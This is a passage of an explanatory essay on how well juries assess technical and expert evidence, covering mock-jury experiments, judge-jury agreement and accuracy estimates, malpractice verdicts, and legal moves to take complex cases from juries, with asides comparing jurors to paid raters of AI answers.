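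Bornstein also describes two experiments from 1997 in which the judge read the same instructions whether or not he believed the defendant was guilty. In the experiment with older adults, his manner influenced verdicts when he read the standard legal wording but not when he read a clearer version. His manner had no effect in the other experiment, where nearly all the participants were students. The result for the older adults resembles that of the PCB trial at Princeton, where credentials mattered only when the testimony was technical. But each version had only 10 to 14 older adults, and nearly half the students were still in high school.

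Fewer studies have tested whether the way a trial is presented affects verdicts. Bornstein found 11, which compared, for example, a transcript with a video. Three found an effect. In two of them, the more realistic presentation led to more guilty verdicts, and in the other it led to fewer. He found no study that varied both the participants and the presentation, so nobody knew whether students reading transcripts differed from other adults watching a trial by more than either comparison alone suggested.

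Schweitzer's project allows an informal comparison of two ways of presenting expert testimony. People online read a two-page summary, while those who came in person watched a video of 35 to 40 minutes. In both settings, the expert's experience most influenced how credible the forensic evidence seemed, and in another experiment the expert's certainty most influenced how strong it seemed. Schweitzer planned to compare the two settings formally but did not report doing so.

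Koehler and colleagues found a worrying exception. Whether the forensic method had been scientifically tested mattered only to the online participants. They differed from the in-person participants in several ways, so the length of the material may not be the reason. Still, the result fits the idea that a short summary draws attention to facts that jurors overlook in a fuller trial. Written experiments may therefore make jurors seem more sensitive to good science than they would be in court.

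### Ratings that bunch at the top

A simulation can also miss a real effect because of how it measures opinions. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023), 569 people recruited online through Prolific read testimony about a bullet from an attempted robbery. A firearms examiner said that the bullet matched the defendant's gun, that it did not match or that the comparison was inconclusive. The 12 versions of the testimony also varied in whether an algorithm supported the examiner's conclusion and whether there were pictures.

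In every version, participants overwhelmingly gave high ratings for the examiner's credibility and for how reliable and scientific the evidence was. Rogers and Vanderplas call this scale compression, because nearly all the answers fell on a few points of the scale. A juror who gave the examiner 7 out of 7 without hearing about the algorithm could not have given a higher rating after hearing about it, even if it had made her much more confident. The experiment therefore can't show that algorithms and pictures have no effect on trust.

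The high ratings may have been sincere, since the testimony gave participants little reason to doubt the examiner. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest that future transcripts include information that might lead people to question the evidence. Jurors may also fail to respond to evidence for reasons unrelated to the scale. In a fingerprint study they cite, the examiner said the match was either 10 times or 100,000 times more likely if the prints were the defendant's. Jurors gave similar estimates in both cases of the chance that the prints were the defendant's.

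Scale compression could affect some of the earlier experiments. When Gittings and colleagues compared a clear explanation with a hesitant one, the hesitant version averaged 5.67 out of 7 for satisfaction, which left little room for the clear one to score higher. But compression probably doesn't explain why McAuliff and Duckworth's jurors didn't give lower ratings to a study with a confound. Their ratings fell significantly when the control group was missing, so the scale could register at least a large loss of trust.

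### Inside real jury rooms

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by watching real juries, but courts rarely allow it. Diamond (2006) recounts in *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* that researchers at the University of Chicago once recorded several civil juries. When someone played one of the tapes at a judicial conference, the uproar led to a law against recording federal deliberations. Courts in Arizona later let Shari Diamond, Mary Rose and colleagues film 50 civil trials and the juries' deliberations, as long as nobody else saw the tapes. The American Bar Foundation (2007) reports that 95% of the jurors agreed to take part.

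The films contradict some common beliefs about juries. In the ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room*, Diamond says jurors are wrongly believed to make up their minds before deliberating, vote immediately and let the majority browbeat everyone else. Most of the Delaware mock juries did vote almost immediately, but they had watched only an hour-long video, so they had less to discuss than a jury that had sat through a whole trial.

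The Arizona jurors' questions to experts showed that they were more interested in the testimony than in credentials, and they corrected one another's mistakes about the evidence. According to Diamond, real jurors are also highly suspicious of plaintiffs who seem to be whining or greedy.

Some jurors knew the subject from their own work. Diamond's *Embedded experts on real juries*, which draws on the filmed deliberations and a survey of 167 trial lawyers, reports that people with relevant occupational training often serve and that some successful lawyers welcome them. This contradicts the common belief that lawyers remove such people, for example by excusing nurses from medical cases. More than half the states no longer excuse anyone automatically because of their occupation.

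A juror with relevant expertise can explain testimony that baffles the others, and mock trials with student jurors mostly leave out this help. But a nurse who tells the other jurors that a dose was normal is giving expert evidence that no judge has screened and no lawyer can challenge. Judges tell jurors to decide from the evidence presented in court but also to use their own experience, which leaves unclear what the nurse may say. Diamond also asked 128 judges and lawyers to evaluate examples of how jurors with expertise behaved, and concludes that excluding such jurors would be too drastic.

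The films have limits as evidence about accuracy. They cover only civil cases in one county, the jurors knew they were being recorded, and other researchers can't check the tapes. They can show one juror correcting another, but the researchers would need to know the science well enough to notice an error that every juror shared.

### Which laboratory results have support from real trials

Hans reports that in studies of real cases, the strength of the evidence is consistently the most important predictor of the verdict. This makes it unlikely that most verdicts depend on an expert's degrees or tone of voice. But the researchers measured strength by asking the judge or the jurors, so a flawed study presented at trial would have counted as strong evidence if it convinced them.

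The table compares the main laboratory results with what researchers have learned from interviews, field experiments and films of real juries.

| Laboratory result | Evidence from real trials | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors consider content as well as cues | Interviewed jurors said they considered both; Arizona jurors asked mostly about content | Supported |
| Credentials matter more when testimony is technical | No direct test | Untested |
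| Jurors distrust experts who earn high fees and testify often | No direct test | Untested |
| An expert's certainty makes a guilty verdict more likely | No direct test, though online and in-person simulations agree that it makes the evidence seem stronger | Untested |
| Jurors miss confounds and experimenter bias | No direct test | Untested |
| An opposing expert makes jurors sceptical of good and bad research alike | No direct test | Untested |
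| Taking notes improves recall | Jurors who could take notes reported no better recall | Contradicted, but only by jurors' own reports |
| Deliberation corrects some mistakes | Arizona jurors corrected one another | Supported for misunderstandings, untested for flawed research |
| Many juries vote almost immediately | Diamond calls this a misconception | Contradicted |

Most of the mock-jury results that suggest jurors can't judge science haven't been tested in real trials. To test them there, researchers would need to know which expert was wrong, and they can't plant a flawed study in a real lawsuit. Diamond (1997) noted that the field also lacked a theory of when a more realistic simulation would give different results.

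Jurors' failure to notice flaws seems more likely to carry over to real trials than the exact size of any credentials effect. McAuliff's participants had the relevant facts in a 15-page summary, and people who hear them once during days of testimony are unlikely to find the flaw more easily on their own. The opposing side might point it out, but mock jurors often missed flaws even when researchers added cross-examination or an opposing expert. The effect of credentials could be larger or smaller in court, because a long trial gives jurors more content to consider but may also leave them too tired to follow it.

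### Online mock jurors and paid raters

Someone paid to rate a chatbot's answers may have more in common with an online mock juror than with a real one. Both can work alone, reading short texts on a screen, and neither has to face the people their decision affects. Rogers and Vanderplas paid participants $8.40 for a task that typically took about 18 minutes, or $28 an hour. Participants who read faster earned more per hour, and a rater paid by the task has the same incentive to hurry. Jurors in Dallas, who according to Diamond used to receive $6 a day, couldn't shorten the trial by listening less closely.

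Features that make online experiments a doubtful guide to juries can therefore make them a better guide to raters. A flaw may be even easier to notice when comparing two answers than in a mock trial, because a mock juror sees only one version of the evidence. A rater who sees a control group in one answer might notice that the other has none. If the same model wrote both answers and made the same mistake in each, comparing them would not reveal it.

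Paired ratings also reduce scale compression. A rater who would give both answers 7 out of 7 still has to choose one, although she may choose the more confident answer if she can't see any other difference.

Raters may also judge hundreds of answers, while a mock juror usually judges one case. Raters could improve with practice if someone tells them which choices were wrong, or they could become careless as the work gets repetitive. Developers can let them look things up, which courts forbid jurors to do. But an ordinary rater has no group to correct her and no opposing expert to question the answer, so experiments without deliberation or cross-examination are closer to her situation than the filmed juries in Arizona.

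## How often jury verdicts are right in technical cases

Mock trials can show whether jurors notice a flaw that researchers planted, but not how often real juries reach the right verdict. Measuring that would require knowing the right verdict in each case, and usually nobody does. DNA tests have proved that some convicted people were innocent, but Spencer notes in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2006) that such cases are too unusual to reveal the error rate in ordinary trials.

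It also isn't obvious what a right verdict is. Suppose a man burgled a house, but the prosecution's only evidence is a blurry photograph. An acquittal is factually wrong but legally correct, because the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Hans adds that many cases, even ones with scientific experts, have no single correct verdict, because the outcome also depends on which witnesses the jurors believe and how they interpret the facts.

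Researchers therefore compare the jury's verdict with the opinion of the presiding judge, a specialist who reviewed the file or a scholar who studied the trial.

### How often judges agree with juries

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges what verdict they would have reached in the jury trials they presided over. *The American Jury* (1966) covers 3,576 criminal trials and 555 judges. The judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of the criminal trials. The figure for civil trials was also 78%.

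*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison using 318 serious criminal trials from Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The table counts each hung jury (one that couldn't agree on a verdict) as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

| Criminal trials | Both convict | Both acquit | Only the judge would convict | Only the jury convicts | Agreement |
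|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | 64% | 14% | 19% | 3% | 78% |
| Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000–2001 | 62% | 13% | 19% | 6% | 75% |

Although the totals are similar, agreement varied widely by location. Excluding hung juries, it was 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in the Phoenix area, but 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington.

In most of the disagreements in both studies, the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted. This can happen even if they see the evidence the same way. If the judge and the jurors all think the defendant is 85% likely to be guilty, a judge who convicts at 80% will disagree with a jury that convicts only at 90%. Eisenberg and colleagues think such a difference in thresholds best explains their results.

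The encyclopedia article *Jury* reports that Kalven and Zeisel attributed 34% of disagreements to the facts alone, 21% to values alone and 45% to a mixture. But Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, point out that Kalven and Zeisel knew the jurors' reasons only from the judges. They also warn that judges may weigh the evidence less carefully when the decision isn't theirs, and that the jury's verdict may influence the one a judge reports. The later study reduced that influence by asking judges to record their own verdicts before the jury returned.

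### Whether difficult evidence lowers agreement

If jurors often misunderstood complex evidence and judges didn't, judges and juries should agree less often as cases become more complex. Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges and jurors to rate each trial's complexity on seven-point scales, then grouped the ratings into three levels. The agreement rates for each level, shown below, exclude hung juries.

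| Feature of the case | Agreement, by the judge's rating | Agreement, by the jurors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence for conviction | 81% of 26 trials | 62% of 29 |
| Medium evidence | 70% of 149 | 68% of 149 |
| Strong evidence | 86% of 113 | 95% of 97 |
| Evidence of low complexity | 76% of 172 | 84% of 45 |
| Evidence of medium complexity | 81% of 104 | 75% of 214 |
| Evidence of high complexity | 54% of 13 | 81% of 16 |

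Agreement between judge and jury depended more clearly on the strength of the evidence than on its complexity. Strength also mattered in one set of trials studied by Kalven and Zeisel, where judge and jury agreed in 91% of the cases the judge considered clear and 59% of those the judge considered close.

The exception for complexity is that agreement was 54% in trials that judges rated highly complex, compared with 78% in the others. But there were only 13 highly complex trials, and if their true rate were also 78%, agreement in seven or fewer would still occur by chance about 5% of the time. The apparent effect disappears when the jurors' ratings are used instead. In their national field experiment, Heuer and Penrod also found no significant relationship between agreement and the complexity of the evidence, the complexity of the law or the quantity of information.

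Hans infers from such results that misunderstanding by jurors is not the main cause of disagreement. That seems right, but the results don't show that jurors understand complex evidence. If judge and jury were each right in only 70% of technical trials, they would still agree in 77% of them if both were right in 58.5% and both were wrong in 18.5%. They could both be wrong in the same trials if the same persuasive expert misled them, and judges in the planted-flaw experiments did miss the flaws that jurors missed.

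Few of these criminal trials were very technical. Hans reports that Richard Lempert, the legal sociologist who described the trade-secrets case, looked for complex jury trials that scholars or journalists had studied in depth. Lempert found 13 that were complex because of their length or subject, including disputes over asbestos, polluted groundwater and junk bonds. He rated 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible and two as low in defensibility.

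In the asbestos trial, several plaintiffs had asbestosis, a lung disease, to varying degrees. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, so the jury awarded damages as if all of them would become as ill as the worst affected. The defence called nobody to explain that the disease varies. Lempert reasonably blamed the lawyers more than the jury, but the jurors still relied on a mistaken belief and couldn't correct it on their own. The economic models predict this kind of failure when the side that would gain from a fact doesn't present it.

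Thirteen trials are too few to estimate an error rate, especially since they had attracted unusual attention. A defensible verdict can also be wrong, since opposite verdicts may both be defensible when the evidence is close.

### What agreement can prove about accuracy

If a judge and a jury answer the same yes-or-no question and agree in 78% of cases, one of them must be wrong in the other 22%. Even if they are never both wrong, their error rates average 11%, so their average accuracy is at most 89%. The jury could still be right every time if the judge were wrong in every disagreement and both were right whenever they agreed.

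A more realistic calculation allows for cases in which both are wrong. If judge and jury are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, their rate of agreement is

r = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = ½(1 + √(2r − 1)).

For r = 0.78, p is about 0.87. The judge and jury are then both right in about 76% of cases and both wrong in about 2%. The equation has a second solution, p = 0.13, because a judge and jury who were each wrong about 87% of the time would agree just as often. We can choose the higher figure only if we have some other reason to believe that courts usually get cases right.

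Spencer, a statistician, applied this method to both sets of criminal trials. He left out hung juries, and this raised agreement to 80% in the older trials and 77% in the newer ones. He estimated that juries were right in at most 89% of the older cases and 87% of the newer ones.

These figures are upper limits only if judges are at least as accurate as juries and the errors of judges and juries are independent or tend to coincide. If judges are 10 percentage points more accurate, the estimate for the newer juries falls from 87% to 82%. It also falls to 82% if seeing the same evidence makes judge and jury agree 6.5 points more often than they would if their errors were independent.

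Spencer also warns that 77% or 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. In the older trials, judges would have convicted 83.5% of defendants and juries convicted 67.9%. If both had chosen verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 62% of the time.

The same formula, applied to Kalven and Zeisel's figures, suggests an accuracy of about 95% in clear cases and 72% in close ones. Both estimates assume that judge and jury are equally accurate and err independently, which is least plausible in a technical case where one misleading expert can sway both.

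### Estimating which way the errors go

Acquitting a guilty person and convicting an innocent one are both errors, but most people consider the second much worse. Spencer's *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (2007) estimates the two separately for the newer trials. Because the defendant's true guilt or innocence is unknown, Spencer uses a statistical model to infer it from the pattern of verdicts and ratings of the evidence. For example, if judge and jury both convict and both call the evidence strong, the model's estimate is that the defendant is very likely guilty.

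| Estimate for the trials studied | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right | 83% | 88% |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 25% | 37% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 14% | 2% |
| Wrongful convictions per 100 trials | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Wrongful acquittals per 100 trials | 9.8 | 1.3 |

Judges come out slightly more accurate overall, but this seems to be because they convict more often and, by the model's estimate, 72% of the defendants were guilty. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. On these estimates, juries wrongly acquitted about 1.4 people for every one they wrongly convicted, while judges would have wrongly acquitted about one for every eight they wrongly convicted.

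The figures are very uncertain. The 25% for juries has a standard error of 7 points, and removing five odd cases, in which jurors convicted after calling the evidence weak, lowers it to 17%. Spencer also reports estimates by Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair, who used a different model for the burglary and car theft cases in the 1950s trials. They estimated that juries were accurate 82% to 84% of the time, close to Spencer's own figure, but that judges were accurate about 99% of the time.

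Convincing but false evidence causes a more basic problem. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match, judge and jury may both convict and call the evidence strong, and the model will then count an innocent defendant as guilty. Spencer acknowledges this weakness. He also stresses that the trials weren't a random sample and that the estimates justify only further studies.

### Malpractice verdicts and doctors' opinions

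In medical malpractice cases, researchers can compare verdicts with the opinions of other doctors, who can review the records and judge whether the care was negligent, as the patient must show. In 1992, Mark Taragin and colleagues compared the outcomes of claims against New Jersey doctors with reviews that physicians had made for the doctors' insurer. Patients were much more likely to receive payment when the reviewers had found the care indefensible. But most of those payments came from settlements, so they show more about the insurer's decisions than about juries.

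*Doctors & Juries* (2007), by the law professor Philip Peters, brings together research on verdicts from seven earlier studies, according to Live Science's *Juries Overwhelmingly Side With Doctors in Malpractice Cases*. ABA Journal's *Opening Statements* gives his main figures.

| Reviewers' opinion of the evidence of negligence | Trials that patients won |
|---|---|
| Strong | 50% |
| Unclear | 20–30% |
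| Weak | 10–20% |

A patient with strong evidence was roughly three times as likely to win as one with weak evidence, so juries were sensitive to the quality of the care, or at least to something closely related. Agreement with the reviewers is better evidence of juries' competence than agreement with a judge, because the reviewers could assess the medicine.

Accuracy is harder to work out because it depends on the mix of cases. If 80 of 100 trials involve weak evidence and 20 involve strong evidence, juries that follow this pattern will agree with the reviewers in about 78 cases, 68 of them weak and 10 strong. A jury that always found for the doctor would agree with them in 80. The real juries would still be more useful, because they would compensate half of the patients with strong cases rather than none.

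Peters found that juries' errors favoured doctors. Doctors and their hired experts were more successful than patients and their experts at persuading juries to reject the reviewers' opinion. This contradicts the common belief among doctors that juries side with injured patients out of sympathy. It also weakens the hope that opposing experts will cancel out each other's influence. Doctors may have done better because their experts were more persuasive, or because jurors trusted the medical profession. Some of these verdicts for doctors may also have been legally correct, because a patient who can't prove negligence in court should lose even if the doctor was negligent.

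The reviewers can be wrong too. They may judge their own profession leniently, and they work from files instead of hearing the witnesses. A jury that disagrees with them may have learned something in court that wasn't in the records.

### Which disputes reach a jury

Most of these comparisons include only disputes that went to trial, which aren't typical. In *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements* (2007), Peters explains that malpractice insurers use informal reviews by other doctors to separate strong claims from weak ones. Patients' lawyers also get independent evaluations to estimate their chances. Settlements depend on the strength of the claim, so an insurer that expects to lose usually has good reason to pay before trial.

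This could partly explain why patients lose half of the trials in which reviewers considered the evidence strong. For example, an insurer might settle 80 of 100 such claims and take the other 20 to trial because it has found weaknesses that the reviewers missed, such as signs that the patient would have been injured even with good care. If juries find for the doctor in 10 of those trials, patients lose half of the trials but receive payment for 90 of the 100 claims. Some of the 10 verdicts for doctors may also be right.

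Selection affects estimates of accuracy in a similar way. Suppose juries would decide 98% of 900 clear disputes correctly, but only 75% of 100 close ones. If all the clear disputes settle, researchers will observe 75% accuracy, although juries would have been right in about 96% of all 1,000. The 75% figure is still the relevant one for anyone whose dispute goes to trial.

In criminal cases, prosecutors decide which charges to bring, and many defendants plead guilty. Eisenberg and colleagues give an example: if Bronx juries had a reputation for acquitting, prosecutors and defence lawyers would consider that when bargaining over pleas, which would change the mix of cases that reached trial. The low agreement in the Bronx might therefore reflect its cases rather than its jurors.

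The same problem makes it difficult to compare judge trials with jury trials. Kimberly Moore's study of American patent trials (2000), which can be highly technical, found that patent holders won more often before juries than before judges. The difference may come from which cases go to juries, rather than from inventors' stories misleading jurors. Either side can usually ask for a jury in a patent case that includes a claim for damages, and lawyers may do so when they think it will help them. Even if the cases were identical, a difference in win rates wouldn't show whether juries favoured patent holders too much or judges favoured them too little. Kalven and Zeisel's method removes the differences between cases, because judge and jury decide the same one, but it still doesn't show which of them is right when they disagree.

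### Why agreement between raters can mislead

A developer who trains an AI system on human ratings can easily measure how often two raters choose the same answer. If neither rater can check the answers, the developer may learn almost nothing about accuracy from how often they agree.

Suppose two raters compare pairs of answers about a subject neither has studied. Working alone, each chooses the more fluent answer 90% of the time, so they agree on 82% of the pairs. If the more fluent answer is correct only half the time, each rater is right only 50% of the time. But a developer who put their 82% agreement into the formula for judges and juries would estimate their accuracy at 90%. The formula fails because their errors aren't independent. When the more fluent answer is wrong, both raters usually choose it.

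Spencer recommends adding a third opinion in future court studies, for example from a retired judge who watches the trial. As with Goldman's experts, an extra opinion adds little unless it is independent of the others. Paying raters to agree could make matters worse by rewarding them for guessing what the others will choose. Spencer similarly warns that court statistics may become corrupted if officials use them to reward or punish.

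Where qualified specialists exist, a developer can have them judge a sample of the answers that the raters judged, as in the malpractice studies. The developer can choose that sample at random, whereas researchers can't randomly choose which disputes reach a jury. The raters' overall rate of agreement with the specialists could still mislead, as it does in malpractice cases. If the more fluent answer is correct in 80% of the pairs, a rater who always chooses it will score 80% without understanding the answers. The developer would learn more from the other 20%, where the rater has to reject the more fluent answer to be right.

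## Taking technical cases away from juries

If jurors can't follow the evidence in a case, a court could have someone else decide it. Hans quotes Albert Osborn, a document examiner who had watched many juries and thought them valuable in their proper field, but who wrote in 1937 that certain technical cases should never go to "an inexperienced and untrained jury". Osborn went further than Learned Hand, whose board of experts would only have advised the jury.

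In American federal courts, the main obstacle to taking technical cases away from juries is the Seventh Amendment to the Constitution, which since 1791 has preserved the right to a jury in "suits at common law" worth more than $20. In England at that time, courts of law used juries and mostly awarded money, while judges in courts of equity sat without juries and could order people to do things, such as hand over property. Federal judges therefore decide whether a party can demand a jury largely by asking which kind of court would have heard a similar claim then. The amendment doesn't mention difficulty, but lawyers who argue for a complexity exception say the right doesn't extend to civil cases too hard for any jury to decide rationally.

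### A footnote and two appeals

The modern argument began with *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970), in which shareholders sued on behalf of their company. The Supreme Court allowed them a jury for any claim on which the company could have had one. In a footnote, the Court listed three things that determine whether an issue belongs to a jury: historical custom, the remedy, and "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". The Court didn't explain the third, and some trial judges took it as permission to refuse juries in very large cases.

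One of those judges presided over a 1978 lawsuit against IBM in which the jurors deadlocked after a trial of about five months. The judge asked the foreman whether a jury should try such a case. The foreman replied that it could if the jurors knew about computers, law and economics, but that his jury knew nothing about them. The judge then ruled that any retrial would have no jury.

Two federal appeals courts then reached opposite conclusions. The *U.S. Financial Securities* case (1979) arose from the collapse of a property company, and the trial judge expected it to last about two years and involve some 100,000 pages of documents. He refused a jury, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, overruled him. Its judges thought a single unexplained phrase in a footnote was too weak a reason to restrict a constitutional right. They also rejected the idea that one judge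 is brighter than a group of jurors working together, and noted that lawyers have to make a complicated case understandable whether a judge or a jury decides it.

In the *Japanese Electronic Products* case (1980), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for decades to drive them out of business with low prices. The two sides had spent nine years gathering evidence and expected the trial to take a year. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, also declined to rely on the footnote. It based its decision on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without due process of law. If jurors can't understand the evidence or the legal rules well enough to decide rationally, the court reasoned, their verdict takes the loser's property arbitrarily, and the right to due process outweighs the right to a jury. The court expected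 such cases to be exceptional. It told trial judges to consider the size of the lawsuit, the difficulty of its concepts and whether the issues could be separated.

This resembles Brewer's intellectual due process, except that Brewer thinks judges fail the test too. The Third Circuit thought a judge would do better partly because a judge can recall witnesses, spend months deciding, and write out reasons that an appeals court can check. Those advantages would remain even if the judge understood the economics no better than the jurors did.

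Judge John Gibbons dissented, calling the jury "a sort of ad hoc parliament" that makes the public more willing to accept what courts do. He feared that people would have less confidence in a single judge's decision. The case never went to trial, so nobody found out who was right. In 1986 the Supreme Court concluded that the alleged conspiracy made little economic sense, since the companies would have had to lose money for decades for profits that might never come, and the lower courts then ended the lawsuit.

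The Supreme Court has never adopted the Third Circuit's exception. In *Granfinanciera v. Nordberg* (1989), it reinterpreted the footnote as concerning whether Congress may assign a type of dispute to an agency or specialised court that has no jury.

### Who decides what a patent means

In *Markman v. Westview* (1996), the Supreme Court took the interpretation of patent claims away from juries without accepting a general exception for complex cases. Markman had patented a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's. Westview's system recorded invoices and payments, so the case depended on whether the word "inventory" in Markman's patent had to include the clothes themselves. A jury heard an expert on the patent's meaning and found for Markman. The trial judge decided that the word did include the clothes and overturned the verdict.

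The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges, not juries, should interpret a patent's claims, the sentences that define what the inventor owns. The historical evidence was unclear, so the Court considered whether judges or juries would do it better. It favored judges because they have more practice interpreting legal documents. The Court also wanted a patent to mean the same thing in every trial, which is hard to achieve if each jury can read it differently. Markman, the patent owner, had argued that jurors are good at judging which expert to believe, but the Court thought that an expert's credibility would usually matter less in these disputes than whether the proposed meaning fitted the whole document. Juries still decide whether a product infringes the patent as the judge has interpreted it.

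Judges also found patents hard to interpret. Kimberly Moore reported in 2001 that the specialist appeals court for patents had rejected about a third of the interpretations it reviewed. David Schwartz (2008) found no sign that trial judges with more experience of interpreting patents were reversed less often. Losing parties choose which rulings to appeal, so the error rate for all rulings is probably lower, and the appeals court can itself be wrong. But the results give little support to the idea that practice alone turns a generalist judge into a specialist.

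### Special juries, the vaccine court and the patent board

Other arrangements put the decision in the hands of people with relevant knowledge or long experience of one kind of case.

| Body | Who decides | How experts are used |
|---|---|---|
| Special jury | Jurors chosen for their education or occupation | Jurors draw on their own knowledge, and each side can still call experts |
| US vaccine court | A special master, usually a lawyer, who hears vaccine claims full time | Families and the government each call medical experts, whom the special master can also question |
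| US Patent Trial and Appeal Board | Three administrative patent judges with legal and scientific training | Experts give evidence mostly in writing, and lawyers question them before the hearing |

English judges used special juries for centuries. In the 1700s Lord Mansfield relied on juries of London merchants to tell him how traders understood their contracts. England abolished the last special juries in 1971, but Delaware still allows courts to order one in a complex civil case. In 1947 the US Supreme Court narrowly upheld New York's version, the "blue ribbon" jury. Manual workers rarely served on these juries, and the defendants in the case, two union officials, argued that they convicted more readily. Choosing jurors for their knowledge can also select for class and opinion. There is little evidence on whether special juries reach more accurate verdicts, and courts now use them too rarely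 to provide much more.

Congress created the vaccine court in 1986, after lawsuits had led several companies to stop making vaccines. Families file claims against the government instead of the manufacturer, and a tax on vaccines pays for the awards. An official table lists injuries and the time within which each must appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the special master hearing the case presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Other families must offer a plausible medical theory, a logical chain of cause and effect, and suitable timing, but they don't need large published studies to support their theory.

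The court's best-known test came from more than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism. Special masters heard test cases and rejected all of them in 2009 and 2010, in agreement with the scientific evidence. The families relied partly on a laboratory's report of measles virus in children's tissue. The virus stores its genes as RNA, which the laboratory's test could detect only after copying it into DNA. An expert for the government, Stephen Bustin, showed that the laboratory had obtained positive results even when it skipped the copying step, so it must have been detecting DNA from another source, probably contamination. The special master, a lawyer, understood this and explained it in his decision.

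The court's accuracy in ordinary claims is harder to judge. Congress wanted the court to be generous when the science was uncertain, so it will sometimes compensate people whom a vaccine didn't injure. Many claims also settle without a finding on causation. Special masters don't have to follow one another's decisions, so the same medical theory can succeed before one and fail before another. The health department also has a conflict of interest, because it promotes vaccination, opposes families' claims and can change the table. A health secretary with strong views could change the table to make compensation easier or harder to get.

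The patent board has reconsidered the validity of granted patents since 2012. Its judges understand more of the technology than most jurors do, but critics complained early on that it cancelled patents too readily. Comparing the board with juries can't settle whether they were right, because the board requires less proof. If the evidence makes a patent 60% likely to be invalid, the board should cancel it, but a jury should uphold it because a court requires "clear and convincing" evidence of invalidity. The specialist appeals court has upheld most of the board's decisions, but it has to defer to the board's findings of fact.

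The evidence of outside pressure is stronger. The patent office once added judges to some panels to make the result match its director's policy. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about two-thirds of the board judges it surveyed had felt pressure to change some aspect of a decision. In October 2025 the director, a political appointee, took over the judges' role of choosing which challenges to hear.

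### A move back towards juries

The Supreme Court approved the patent board in 2018, reasoning that the government grants patents and may therefore reconsider them without a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it refused to extend this reasoning to securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors. One of the agency's judges heard the case, and the agency fined him and his firm $300,000. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had a right to a jury because fraud was a familiar claim in the courts of law of 1791, and those courts, unlike courts of equity, imposed financial penalties as punishment.

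The majority relied on history and on the need to keep the government from acting as both accuser and judge, and didn't claim that jurors understand hedge funds better than the agency's judges do. The dissenters answered that Congress had long given such cases to agencies and that many agencies depended on the practice. The ruling leaves the patent board in place. It also leaves the vaccine court in place, because people who bring claims against the federal government have no Seventh Amendment right to a jury.

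### England's long argument over fraud trials

England and Wales have had something like a complexity exception in civil cases for decades. Civil juries have almost disappeared there. A party to a fraud claim can normally still ask for one, but a judge may refuse if the case needs a long examination of accounts or a scientific investigation. The political argument has therefore been about juries in criminal fraud trials.

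In 1986 a committee under Lord Roskill recommended that a judge and two people with business expertise try complex fraud cases instead of a jury. The committee thought many jurors couldn't follow such cases, but a 1981 law prevented it from checking this by asking jurors about their deliberations. One member, Walter Merricks, dissented. The government kept juries and created the Serious Fraud Office, which the committee had also proposed. In 2003 Parliament passed a provision allowing judges to try serious frauds alone, but no government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2012.

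In 2005, a fraud trial over the extension of London's Jubilee line collapsed after 21 months, and reformers often cited it. The researcher Sally Lloyd-Bostock interviewed the jurors and found that they had a good grasp of the evidence despite long interruptions. The case is therefore poor evidence that jurors don't understand fraud, although a single jury can't show that they generally do.

The latest attempt followed a 2025 review of the criminal courts by Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge. According to JUSTICE, a law reform charity that opposes limits on jury trial, his main proposals were that a judge and two magistrates would replace the jury where the likely sentence was three years or less, and that a judge alone would try certain serious and complex cases, such as fraud. The government's first plan would have sent the less serious cases to a single judge, without the magistrates,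 according to LBC's *Government scraps controversial plans to curb jury trials*.

After strong opposition, ministers dropped that part in October 2026. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) kept judge-alone trials for "technical and lengthy" fraud and financial offences. It justified them by the personal and financial burden that months-long trials place on jurors, which is a different argument from Roskill's.

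The plan for fraud cases had already divided MPs in April. In the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026), the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, described a fraud run through shell companies in several countries, with thousands of pages of bank records and expert accounting evidence. Yasmin Qureshi, a Labour MP and former prosecutor, answered that she had never seen a jury that looked confused. She argued that a prosecutor has to connect the documents for a judge just as for a jury, so confusion is a failure of advocacy. Another MP cited Geoffrey Rivlin, a retired judge, who thinks that juries impose discipline on lawyers and that fraud trials often depend on whether someone was dishonest, which isn't a technical question.

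Qureshi's experience is some evidence, but a prosecutor can't tell from jurors' faces whether they have understood an accountant. Rivlin's argument is stronger because it is based on what the jurors have to decide. If everyone agrees where the money went and disputes only whether the defendant knew, the jury may need little accounting, just as the jurors in Lempert's trade-secrets case needed little chemistry.

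MPs also disagreed about which cases the clause would cover. Under the April draft, a single listed offence, such as money laundering, could make a whole case eligible for trial without a jury. Kieran Mullan, a Conservative, objected that someone also accused of serious violence could lose a jury for both charges. The committee rejected his amendment by nine votes to six.

Evidence that judge-alone trials save time is also thin. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 5*, an MP questioned the estimate that such trials would be 20% shorter and asked for an independent study. The Justice Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, concluded that the government should have provided firmer evidence of the savings alongside the bill.

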